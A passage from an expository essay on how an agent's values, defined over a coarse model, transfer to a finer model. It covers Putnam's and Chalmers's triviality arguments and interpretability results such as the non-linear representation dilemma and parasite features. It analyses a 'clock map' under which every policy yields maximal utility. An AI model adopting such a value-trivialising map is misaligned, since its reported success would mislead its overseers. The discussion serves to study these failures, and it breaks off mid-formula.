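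The choice of map can matter a lot to an agent that values an intermediate variable. Suppose the agent's coarse model is M, it values the second pair matching (B₂ = 1), and it learns that the world works like M*. It could identify B₂ with whether D₁ = D₂, or with whether A₃ = A₄. Both maps are exact if interventions can only set the inputs. Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so that D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0. Both maps give the agent a utility of 0. If the agent then forces D₁ to 0, the first map gives it full utility, even though the second pair still doesn't match.

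### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many maps remain in networks small enough to search. They asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find understandable algorithms inside trained neural networks. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

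They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed every subnetwork that still computes XOR when the rest is removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in the subnetwork as a logic gate, by choosing a threshold that divides its activations into 0 and 1. Starting from the algorithm, they took a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could correspond to its intermediate steps. To test a match, they recorded a variable's value on one input, inserted it during a run on another input, and checked that the network and the formula gave the same output. A match had to pass this test for every pair of inputs.

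The table gives the results for this network and for another of the same size, also trained on XOR.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetworks that compute XOR | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those subnetworks as logic gates | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that match | 2 | 4 |

The two formulas tested on the first network matched it in 159 different ways altogether.

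The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one subnetwork of the second network. In 12 of them, the threshold for a certain neuron in the first hidden layer is −0.003, and the neuron means "not both inputs are 1". In the other 12, the threshold is 0.321, and the same neuron means "neither input is 1". The two meanings differ when exactly one input is 1. An agent that valued this neuron being in state 1 would assign those inputs opposite utilities under the two interpretations.

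The large counts come from the weaker test. A subnetwork passes it if its outputs are right and its gates are consistent, whether or not the full network relies on it. The stricter test, which inserts values, reduced 56 formulas to 4. But Méloux and colleagues also undercounted in some respects, because they read gates only from single neurons and treated exchanging 0 and 1 as a trivial relabelling. The exchange isn't trivial for an agent that values one of the two.

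Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations found from the network side from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found from the algorithm side from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers alone. Whether language models have the same problem is an open question, because nobody can search them exhaustively.

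Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria from causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider a pragmatic answer, that several explanations are acceptable if each can be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. This answer is adequate for a utility function that depends only on the output, because all the explanations agree on the output, but it fails for one that depends on an intermediate step.

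### Fine models of different parts of the world

An agent may learn the details of only part of what its coarse model describes. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) extends abstraction to this case by mapping several fine models into parts of one coarse model. In its example, the coarse model describes deer, squirrels, their predators and human hunting. One detailed model covers hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes, while another covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. Both have to fit the same coarse variables for deer and squirrels, so each model can provide evidence against a map that looks acceptable when only the other is considered.

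This evidence may leave more than one possibility. Schooltink and Zennaro relate their method to the causal marginal problem of finding all joint causal models consistent with several overlapping ones. There are generally many such models. The framework compares maps by measuring the largest discrepancy between abstracting before an intervention and abstracting after it. This measure can show that counting both red and fallow deer as deer predicts better than counting only red deer. If both maps had an error of zero, the agent could not use the measure to determine whether fallow deer matter.

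## Triviality arguments about unrestricted maps

The definitions above all restrict which maps an agent may use. Philosophers working on different subjects have argued that, without such restrictions, almost any description fits almost anything. If they are right, an agent free to choose any map could assign any value to any state of the world.

### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell claimed that we know the qualities of our own perceptions, but only the structure of the unperceived events that cause them. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that knowledge of structure alone is almost no knowledge. Two systems, each with its own relation, have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one are related exactly when their counterparts in the other are. For example,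 a group of people, some of whom are acquainted, has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between each acquainted pair.

Suppose four people form a ring, so that each knows exactly two of the others. Any four stones have the same structure under some relation. We can number the stones, list the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, and define the relation as "appears as a pair on this list". Russell's own definition of a relation allows this. So if we learn that the stones form a ring under some relation, we learn only that there are four of them. Newman argued that, in the same way, if we know only that the world has a certain structure under some relation, we know nothing about it except how many things it contains.

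Newman argued that Russell could not defend himself by saying that a mere list of pairs is not a real relation. Suppose we have named four events a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that holds between a and each of the others, but not among the others. "Having names from different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is not a list. To exclude it, Russell would have to say that it is trivial while other relations are important. But if all we know about relations is which things they connect, we have no basis for comparing their importance. Newman concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as the causal proximity of two events. According to *Is Structure Not Enough?*, philosophers hardly noticed this argument until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985.

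An agent with a new fine model is better off than Russell in one respect, because the fine model specifies which microstate follows which. The agent can choose only how to group the microstates. Hilary Putnam's theorem concerns how much the agent can do with that choice.

### Putnam's theorem and Searle's wall

Putnam was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to implement the right computation. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he claimed that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton is a finite set of states with a rule for which state comes next. If this theorem is true, a rock implements whatever automaton a human mind implements.

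Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the central part of the proof, which goes as follows.

1. An ordinary open system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock always reaches it.
2. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Let s1 be the set of total states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
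3. Choose an automaton, for example one that alternates between A and B. Over seven stages it goes through the sequence ABABABA.
4. Define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock now goes through ABABABA too.
5. Being in A causes the rock to go into B. Given that the rock is in A at some moment, and given the conditions at its boundary, a mathematically omniscient being could work out the rock's exact total state, on the assumption that physical quantities change continuously. From this, the later boundary conditions and the laws of nature, the being could work out that the rock will be in B during the next minute.

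The same procedure works for any other automaton that takes no input. One writes out its sequence of states and groups the stages of the rock to match.

Putnam's automaton is the coarse model from the five-microstate example, which alternated between states 0 and 1. His definitions of A and B are a coarse-graining map with two cells. Some critics object that the cells change with time. Chalmers replies that each cell is a fixed set of physical states, and that Putnam uses the times only to pick out those states.

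Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, attacked the idea that the mind is a program and the brain its hardware. His argument is similar to Putnam's but less detailed. Shagrir reports in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that Searle argued that the wall behind him implements Wordstar, a word processor of the time. He reasoned that so much goes on among the wall's molecules that some pattern in it must match the steps of the program. Searle concluded that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics" (quoted in *Searle's Argument*), meaning that a physical process counts as a computation only relative to an observer who interprets it that way.

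### A map that makes every policy optimal

Putnam's construction has a drastic consequence for an agent that may use any map it likes. Suppose the fine model includes a clock that no action affects, so that every microstate records the time. Let b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on be the best history that the coarse model allows, meaning the sequence of coarse states with the highest total utility. Now define the map by

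φ(x) = bₜ for every microstate x in which the clock shows t.

Whatever the agent does, the clock will show t at time t, so the induced utility at that time will be U(bₜ). The total over time is therefore U(b₀) + U(b₁) + U(b₂) + … under every policy. This is the maximum, so every policy is optimal.

De Blanc's corridor can illustrate this. Suppose an agent that values being at the right end starts at the left end and discovers both the fifth position and a clock on the wall. In the old corridor, its best history was to walk to position 4 and stay there.

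| Time on the clock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New position if the agent always steps right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| New position if the agent always steps left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old position under the clock map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Induced utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that spends the whole time pushing against the left wall gets the same utility as one that walks to the right end.

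The agent could get a similar result from a cruder map that sends every microstate to the best coarse state. The clock map is harder to dismiss because it produces a history that the old model allows. It also satisfies the exactness condition for steps to the right. From any microstate, a step right advances the clock by one, and the old position under the map changes just as the old model predicts. Apart from its observations, an agent that had only stepped right would have no evidence against the clock map.

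The clock map breaks the constraint on the effects of actions for steps to the left. The old model predicts that a step left from position 2 leads to position 1, but under the map it leads to position 3. In causal abstraction terms, the old model is no longer an exact transformation once the allowed interventions include a step left.

Requiring the map to be exact for every action blocks the result. If the agent starts from a microstate x in the fine model and from φ(x) in the coarse one, and takes the same actions in both, then the two histories agree under the map at every step, so each sequence of actions has the same total utility in both models. All sequences can therefore be optimal in the fine model only if they were all optimal in the coarse one, in which case the choice between them already made no difference to total utility.

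### Counterfactuals, clocks and dials

Chalmers's first reply to Putnam is similar. He argues that an implementation must satisfy *strong conditionals*: if the system were in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it would go into a state that maps to B. It is not enough that B happened to follow A on one occasion.

Putnam's rock fails to implement the automaton for two reasons. First, its transitions were not reliable, since a slightly different environment after 12:01 could have knocked it into a state outside both A and B. This is easy to miss because step 5 of the proof gives the omniscient being the later boundary conditions, which amounts to assuming that no such disturbance occurs. Second, the construction covers only the states that come up in one run. If the automaton has a further state C that leads to D, nothing in the rock has to correspond to that rule.

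Putnam had already objected that counterfactuals of this kind depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that his conditionals don't involve similarity, because they cover all, or perhaps most, of the situations in which the system is in the state. In this respect they are like laws of nature.

He then shows that a rock needs only two parts to pass the test. One is a *clock*, which reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. The other is a *dial*, which stays in whatever position someone leaves it. Marks on the rock could serve as a dial. The notation [i, j] stands for clock state i and dial position j. In an example automaton, A leads to B, and both B and C lead to A.

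- With the dial at 1, map [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1], … to A, B, A, …
- With the dial at 2, map [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2], … to C, A, B, …

The dial is at 1, so C never occurs. But if the rock were in the state that maps to C, it would go next into a state that maps to A, as the automaton requires. More dial positions can cover any other states that have not occurred, and a clock that never runs out ensures that every state has a successor. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without input, even if implementation requires the strong conditionals to hold.

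Chalmers attributes the triviality to the use of automata without input. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed path from each starting state until it enters a loop, and he compares a system with only one possible course to a wind-up toy. An automaton without input corresponds to a coarse model without actions. The counterfactual condition rules out maps that fit a single run by luck, but it still allows the clock map unless the counterfactuals include what would happen if the agent acted differently.

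Other philosophers doubt that counterfactuals should matter at all. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues for a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the sequence of states it goes through on one run. Chalmers himself mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Disabling a part of a system that was not going to do anything anyway changes the counterfactuals, but it seems odd that this should change the system's conscious experience. This worry is serious for someone judging how good a finished history was, but less serious for an agent choosing what to do, because to compare two actions the agent needs to know what would follow from each, including the one it won't take.

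### Records of the inputs

For an automaton with inputs, Putnam makes a weaker claim than that everything implements it. He claims that any system with the right relation between inputs and outputs does. Chalmers objects that Putnam's construction again covers only the inputs the system actually received, but he finds a repair for this too. He adds an *input memory*, a part of the system that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. One can then map each state of the memory to the state the automaton would be in after those inputs. If the system also has a dial for the states that no input sequence reaches, every conditional holds.

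For example, suppose one automaton always outputs zero, and another laboriously tests whether its input is a prime number and then outputs zero either way. A device that implements the first will also implement the second if it is given a dial and an input memory. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows.

The agent's actions are inputs to the world, so the same trick works on the corridor. If the fine model includes a recorder that logs every step the agent attempts, we can map each microstate to the position the agent would have reached in the old corridor, given the log. This map satisfies the exactness condition for both actions at every microstate, although no map from the five positions alone can do so. It also preserves the old ranking of policies and, unlike the clock map, gives the agent a reason to step right.

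But the log map does not depend on the agent's position in the new corridor. If the agent takes three steps right from the left end, it reaches new position 4, and the log map places it at the old right end, worth 1. If it instead takes four steps right and one step left, it also ends at new position 4, but the log map places it at old position 3, worth 0.

The agent's observations rule out the log map in this case. After three steps right, the old model predicts that the agent will see the right end, but the agent sees neither end. Chalmers's result has the same proviso, since it applies only to systems whose outputs are already right. In a dark corridor, where the agent saw nothing, the log map would pass every test so far. The same problem arises with any valued feature that the agent can influence but never observe, directly or through its effects.

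In *Triviality arguments against functionalism*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) asks how far this kind of problem extends. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning its causes and effects. In his own summary, in *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith describes a dilemma for them and says that he extends the arguments behind it. Either a functional description applies trivially to any complex system, or it only describes behaviour. The clock map illustrates the first possibility and the log map the second. If an agent values people and identifies them by their functional organization alone, it may find them in every rock, or it may be unable to tell them apart from anything that behaves the same way.

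Chalmers gives another argument for the behavioural side, one that does not assume an input memory. By a standard theorem, any two automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common simpler automaton that also has this behaviour. If we count what the simpler automaton leaves out as mere detail, then two systems that behave alike are mentally alike. He takes this as a reason either to keep the detail or not to describe minds as automata whose states have no parts.

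### Separate parts for separate variables

Chalmers gives the states parts. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, each state has several components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape, and a rule specifies how each component changes depending on the others and on the input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component. It must also behave correctly in every combination of component states, including those that would never arise by themselves.

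This blocks the log map once the coarse state has more than one component. Suppose the old model also includes a lamp, with a switch that turns it on only if the agent is at the right end. The position and the lamp must now correspond to separate regions of the world, so a single log is not enough. Two recorders that each log every action would work in normal operation, with the position read from one and the lamp from the other. Now suppose someone tampers with the first recorder after the agent has taken three steps right, so that it indicates the left end. If the agent then presses the switch, the old model predicts that the lamp stays off, because the position read from the first recorder is the left end. But the second recorder still contains three steps right and a press of the switch, which maps to a lit lamp.

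To pass the test, each region would have to keep a record of all the others as well as of the inputs. With three components, the records would triple at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer than at the start. Chalmers concludes that no practically possible system could implement a combinatorial automaton in this way. He still thinks a correct account should exclude such systems in principle. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring that each part be causally relevant, but does not work out either idea.

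Requiring each component to have its own region may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a variable's value around, so the variable has no fixed region. But if components can correspond to arbitrary features of the whole system, anything that implements the corresponding automaton without parts also implements the combinatorial one. Geiger and colleagues allow reversible changes of variables, which also removes the requirement of separate regions, and triviality returns if a theory allows all such changes.

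Requiring separate regions therefore rules out maps that use a record in place of the world, at least when the coarse model has several interacting parts. It still allows every map that matches genuine parts to genuine parts. In the example with two switches and two lamps, the switches and lamps are all separate things, and the coarse model fits either pair.

Chalmers acknowledges that a system normally implements several automata, and that an observer may choose which of them to talk about. This doesn't worry him, because whether the system implements any given automaton is still an objective matter. That is enough to answer Searle's claim that his wall implements Wordstar, since the wall almost certainly lacks the program's causal organization. An agent translating its values is in a different position, because two maps can both fit objectively and still imply different judgments about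 what is good.

The dispute over implementation continues. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, lists Putnam and Searle on one side and Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini on the other.

### Natural properties

A more direct response to Putnam is that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a proper physical state, because its members have nothing in common except when they occurred. David Lewis developed the best-known version of this response, against a different argument of Putnam's that generalizes Newman's. That argument, which van Fraassen quotes, starts with a theory that is ideal by every test we could apply, meaning that it is consistent, simple, and correct about everything we observe. If the theory and the world both contain infinitely many things, logic guarantees that the theory is true under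 some interpretation with exactly as many objects as the world. We can match those objects one to one with the things in the world and let the theory's words refer accordingly. The theory is then true, so it seems that an ideal theory could not be false.

Lewis replied that, among the interpretations that fit what we say, the correct one assigns our words the most natural properties. Some properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and others are more or less natural depending on how simply one can define them in terms of these. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, and that "natural" can be reinterpreted like any other word. Lewis responded that if some properties are in fact more natural, they are better candidates for what our words refer to, whether or not anyone has a theory that says so.

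This avoids the regress, but it assumes that the world comes with a ranking of properties. Newman had already rejected a similar assumption about relations, because he thought it absurd to make importance one of the basic, unanalysable qualities of things in the world. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out the trivial maps. Geiger and colleagues add that a purely interventionist account of explanation cannot supply naturalness. On that account, an explanation is good if it shows how to control a system and what would happen if things were different, and an unnatural map can meet that standard perfectly.

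Even if Lewis is right about the ranking, an agent would need some way to discover it. It can't do this just by comparing the lengths of definitions, because those lengths depend on which terms it starts with. In a language with a basic word for "named in a different alphabet", the trivial relation in Newman's example has a definition as short as any other.

Naturalness also rules out fewer maps than it may appear to. It counts against Putnam's cells, which group unrelated states of a rock, but not against the clock map, because time is as natural a quantity as position and "read the clock and stop at 4" is a short rule. Only the failed predictions about steps to the left exclude that map. Naturalness also doesn't settle what an agent should count as carbon. "Six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" are both simple descriptions in nuclear physics. The first is a little shorter, but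 that is a weak reason for an agent to be indifferent between the isotopes.

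## The triviality theorem for neural networks

Chalmers excluded many trivial maps by requiring each variable of an algorithm to have its own part of the physical system. Researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks usually relax this requirement, because a network may spread one variable over many neurons. They first apply a reversible change of variables, then look for the parts among the new variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every reversible change is allowed, then under a few assumptions any algorithm for a task (the coarse model) fits any network that performs the task (the fine model).

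### Alignment maps and interchange interventions

A neural network computes in layers, each calculated from the one before. Each layer is a list of numbers, the *activations* of its neurons. In the circuit M from the earlier example, B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. To test whether a network implements a circuit like M, researchers usually use an *interchange intervention*, as Méloux and colleagues did.

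1. Choose a base input in which the first pair matches and the second doesn't. M has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so it outputs 0.
2. Run the network on a source input whose first pair doesn't match, and record the activations that supposedly encode B₁.
3. Run the network on the base input, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the result with M. Changing B₁ to 0 makes it equal to B₂, so M now outputs 1. The network passes if it also outputs 1.

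*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of such tests that the network passes on examples the researcher did not use to find the activations. Guessing gives about 50 percent in this task.

An *alignment map* is a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into the same number of new values, called latent variables. It is used when the algorithm's variables do not correspond to particular neurons. The researcher assigns some of the latent variables to each variable of the algorithm. To intervene, the researcher converts the activations into latent variables, swaps the relevant ones, converts everything back, and runs the rest of the network.

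For example, an alignment map could convert the activations of two neurons into their sum and their difference. If the base input produces activations 3 and 1, the latent variables are 4 and 2. If the source input produces activations 5 and 5, the latent variables are 10 and 0. Replacing the base input's sum with the source input's gives 10 and 2, which converts back to activations 6 and 4. Neither input produces this pair, and perhaps no input does.

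Researchers find alignment maps by training. They decide in advance how many latent variables each variable of the algorithm gets, and then adjust the map solely to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's.

### The theorem

The theorem has five assumptions.

1. *Countable inputs.* One could list all possible inputs in a sequence, as with sentences or digital images.
2. *Injectivity.* Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
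3. *Output-surjectivity.* For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that output.
4. *Matching order of computation.* The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. *Success.* The network gives the right answer to every input.

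Given these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network agree with the algorithm under every interchange intervention, including combinations of them. Every swapped value must come from a run of the network, so the theorem does not cover interventions that insert arbitrary values.

The proof is easiest to follow for a layer with two latent variables, one assigned to a variable of the algorithm and one spare. Because the inputs can be listed, so can the activation patterns they produce. There are more real numbers than items on any such list, so the alignment map can give each pattern its own code number and set both latent variables to that number. If x and y are the codes for two inputs, the first input produces (x, x) and the second (y, y). Each latent variable alone identifies the input, so it determines the value of every variable of the algorithm.

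A swap with the first input as base and the second as source produces (y, x). No input produces this pair, so the alignment map can convert it back into any activation pattern not already in use. The pair determines what the algorithm would output if it took its variable from the source and everything else from the base. The map converts the pair into a pattern that makes the rest of the network give that output. Output-surjectivity guarantees that such a pattern exists. Small changes to the pattern leave the output the same, so there are enough patterns for every pair to have its own. The full proof repeats this layer by layer and extends the map to the patterns that never occur.

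Without a swap, the alignment map converts each pattern into its code and back, which changes nothing. The network must therefore already give the right answers by itself, so the fifth assumption is necessary.

In this construction the alignment map carries out the algorithm. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. The latent variables resemble Chalmers's input memory, since each is a complete record of the input. Chalmers thought such records would become too large for any practical system, but an exact real number can hold unlimited information. Actual computers store activations with limited precision, so the theorem describes an idealized network.

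The other assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind current language models, satisfy the injectivity assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random, again assuming exact real numbers. Output-surjectivity can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

### Alignment with untrained networks

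The proof doesn't show that anyone could find the map it describes, so Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps from three classes and compared the results.

- The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable of the algorithm must occupy particular neurons.
- Orthogonal linear maps rotate or reflect the space of activations.
- Non-linear maps are themselves reversible neural networks, which become more complex as one adds layers or neurons.

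Their main experiment used hierarchical equality, the task that M solves, with four numbers representing each object. A perceptron (a simple layered network) with three layers of 16 neurons learned the task almost perfectly. They compared the network with M, with a version of M that computes only B₁ separately, and with an algorithm that just stores the first object and does all the computation in the last step.

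The identity map generally did worst. Under linear maps, accuracy for M and its one-variable version fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network stores these variables in its earlier layers. Under non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so where the variables appeared to be stored depended on the class of maps.

The most complex maps also reached more than 80 percent on an untrained perceptron with random weights. The theorem doesn't apply to this network because it can't do the task. But every test involved a swap, after which the alignment map can supply the answer the network lacks. As the perceptron learned the task, simpler maps gradually became sufficient.

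By contrast, accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50 percent under all three classes of map, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the perceptron had lost the information. Among 1.28 million inputs, no two produced the same activations, so injectivity seemed to hold. But in the third layer, the smallest distance between the activations of two inputs that agreed on both B₁ and B₂ was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed on B₁ or B₂. To match this algorithm, an alignment map has to separate states that the perceptron has placed very close together.

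A non-linear map could do this for 1,000 training examples, reaching 99 percent on them. With the full 1.28 million, it did not exceed 55 percent even on its training examples. Sutter and colleagues conclude that their maps probably lacked the capacity to represent the complicated function in the proof. Limiting capacity can therefore exclude some algorithms, though in this experiment it did not exclude M on an untrained network.

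They found the same pattern in language models. In the *indirect object identification* task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The four models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, came from the Pythia suite, whose developers published versions from many stages of training. Only the two largest ever learned the task.

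Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of all four sizes. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training onward. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

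This last result makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Allowing only linear maps also risks missing real structure. Other researchers have found, for example, that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single linear direction can't capture. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may be too weak, unrestricted maps fit everything, and there is no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow between those extremes.

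An older version of the problem arose with probes, small models that researchers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex enough probe could memorize the answers. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorize, reporting accuracy together with complexity, or preferring probes with short descriptions, but they never settled on one remedy.

### Generalization as a restriction

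Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. They consider allowing only a narrower class of translations, or requiring an independent account of what the network's internal states represent. But they accept these algorithms as implemented, as with M*, though not necessarily as good explanations. They read the proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm, even if nobody could follow the recipe in practice.

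They doubt we could ask for more than the theorem provides if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But we usually see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases or after further training, and the task may have no precise boundary. A map that relies on features foreign to how the network works is unlikely to help with any of this. They expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

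Geiger and colleagues also say that the maps were hard to find and that even reversible neural networks with many layers could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but the same kind of map matched M almost perfectly. The difficulty of learning trivial maps is therefore less of a safeguard than they suggest.

A further experiment by Sutter and colleagues better supports the emphasis on generalization. In their main language model experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in the training sentences. When the researchers used entirely different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialized 410 million parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still aligned perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The maps for the random model had apparently depended on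 particular names, while those for the trained model relied on something that applied to names in general. This is only one task and one model, but unlike the original test, this one distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with an imaginary language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's output. They then ask whether the model follows the absurd rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

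The map from the earlier example, which converts two activations into their sum and difference, is enough to make it look as if it does. Suppose the gender neuron's activation is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. A second neuron makes the verb singular when its activation is negative and plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so this neuron starts at −1.

| | Gender neuron | Verb neuron | Sum | Difference |
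|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Source input: "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Base input with the sum from the source | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

After the swap, the verb neuron is at 2, so the model writes "are", as the absurd rule predicts. The reverse swap puts the verb neuron at −4, so the model writes "is", which also fits the rule. The gender neuron still has no effect on the verb within the model. Only the alignment map connects the two, by mixing them when it converts the latent variables back into activations.

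The paper calls this a parasite feature and proves that the problem is general. Suppose one direction in a layer separates inputs by some feature, and another direction steers the output. If the separation is clear enough, some reversible linear map will make the network appear to use the feature to choose the output, whether or not it does. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

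The researchers also found parasite features in real models. They used a class of maps only slightly larger than the rotations, each consisting of a rotation followed by a reversible linear map of two dimensions. With these maps they could make a one-billion-parameter Pythia model appear to follow the absurd rule about gender.

Their other example is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and it might do so by computing whether the ones digits produce a carry. Adding 27 and 64 produces a carry and gives 91, so removing the carry should change the answer to 81. Rotations had not located such a variable, but the slightly larger class of maps did, and the swaps worked well on held-out test examples. Closer inspection showed that the map had linked two perpendicular directions, one that separated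 sums with a carry from sums without and another that raised or lowered the answer by ten.

The researchers deleted these two dimensions to see whether Llama used them. Its accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 percent to 98.8 percent, while deleting two random dimensions made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the dimensions can control the answer but that addition doesn't depend on them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

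The held-out examples did not reveal that this map was spurious, because they were sums of the same kind as the training examples. Requiring a map to generalize therefore rules out spurious maps only if the new cases differ from the old ones in a way that makes such maps fail, and someone has to guess what that difference might be.

### Fixing the admissible class before testing

Suppose an agent has the coarse model M and values the second pair matching (B₂ = 1). The agent's fine model is a network that satisfies the five assumptions. When the network runs normally, each of its states has the same utility under every map built as in the proof, because the state identifies the input and M determines from the input whether the second pair matches.

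The maps can disagree once the agent can put the network into states that no input produces. M outputs 1 if both pairs match or if neither does. The proof uses one activation pattern for a swap that leaves M with two matches and another for a swap that leaves it with none. Both patterns make the network output 1, so exchanging them gives a second alignment map that passes all the same tests. A state worth 1 under one map is then worth 0 under the other, so the non-uniqueness is value-relevant, and no interchange intervention can remove it.

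The agent also can't solve the problem by choosing the class whose best map agrees most with the old model. If one class contains another, the larger class's best map scores at least as well on any set of tests, because the larger class includes the smaller one's best map. Maximizing agreement therefore favours ever larger classes, up to the unrestricted class in which every algorithm fits. For agreement to count as evidence for a map, the agent must have some other reason to limit the class and must set the limit before looking at the scores.

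Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) describe one such limit exactly in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*. They assume that the fine variables are already grouped into blocks, one for each coarse variable. They allow any reversible change within a block, and variables may also move to new positions if the record of which block they belong to moves with them. These changes preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks, and any other reversible change breaks at least one.

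Their example of a forbidden change starts with two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, each in its own block. The change replaces X₁ with a new variable Y₁ that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ, and renames X₂ to Y₂. Setting X₁ to 0 now means copying Y₂ into Y₁, so a simple intervention on one block depends on the other. The translation between circuits M* and M mixes two variables in the same way. If each variable is its own block, an agent that followed this rule would deny that M* implements M, while Geiger and colleagues accept that it does.

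The rule makes the choice within each block harmless, but it assumes the agent knows the blocks. An agent that doesn't know them could still test a proposed map on new kinds of input, or remove the part that supposedly carries the valued variable and check whether the old model correctly predicts what happens. These tests can reveal that a map computes the algorithm itself or links unrelated features, but the agent can't use them to choose between two genuine matches, such as the two switches and their lamps.

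## Choices of macrostate in statistical mechanics

Physicists face a similar choice whenever they describe a gas by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, instead of by its molecules. Different sets of quantities can describe the same gas accurately but give it different entropies, and entropy limits how much work anyone can get out of the gas.

In classical physics, a microstate of a gas consists of the position and momentum of every molecule. The set of all microstates is the *phase space*. It has 6N dimensions for N simple particles, because each particle needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum. The chosen quantities divide the phase space into cells, which physicists call *macrostates*. The Boltzmann entropy of a macrostate is

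S = k ln W,

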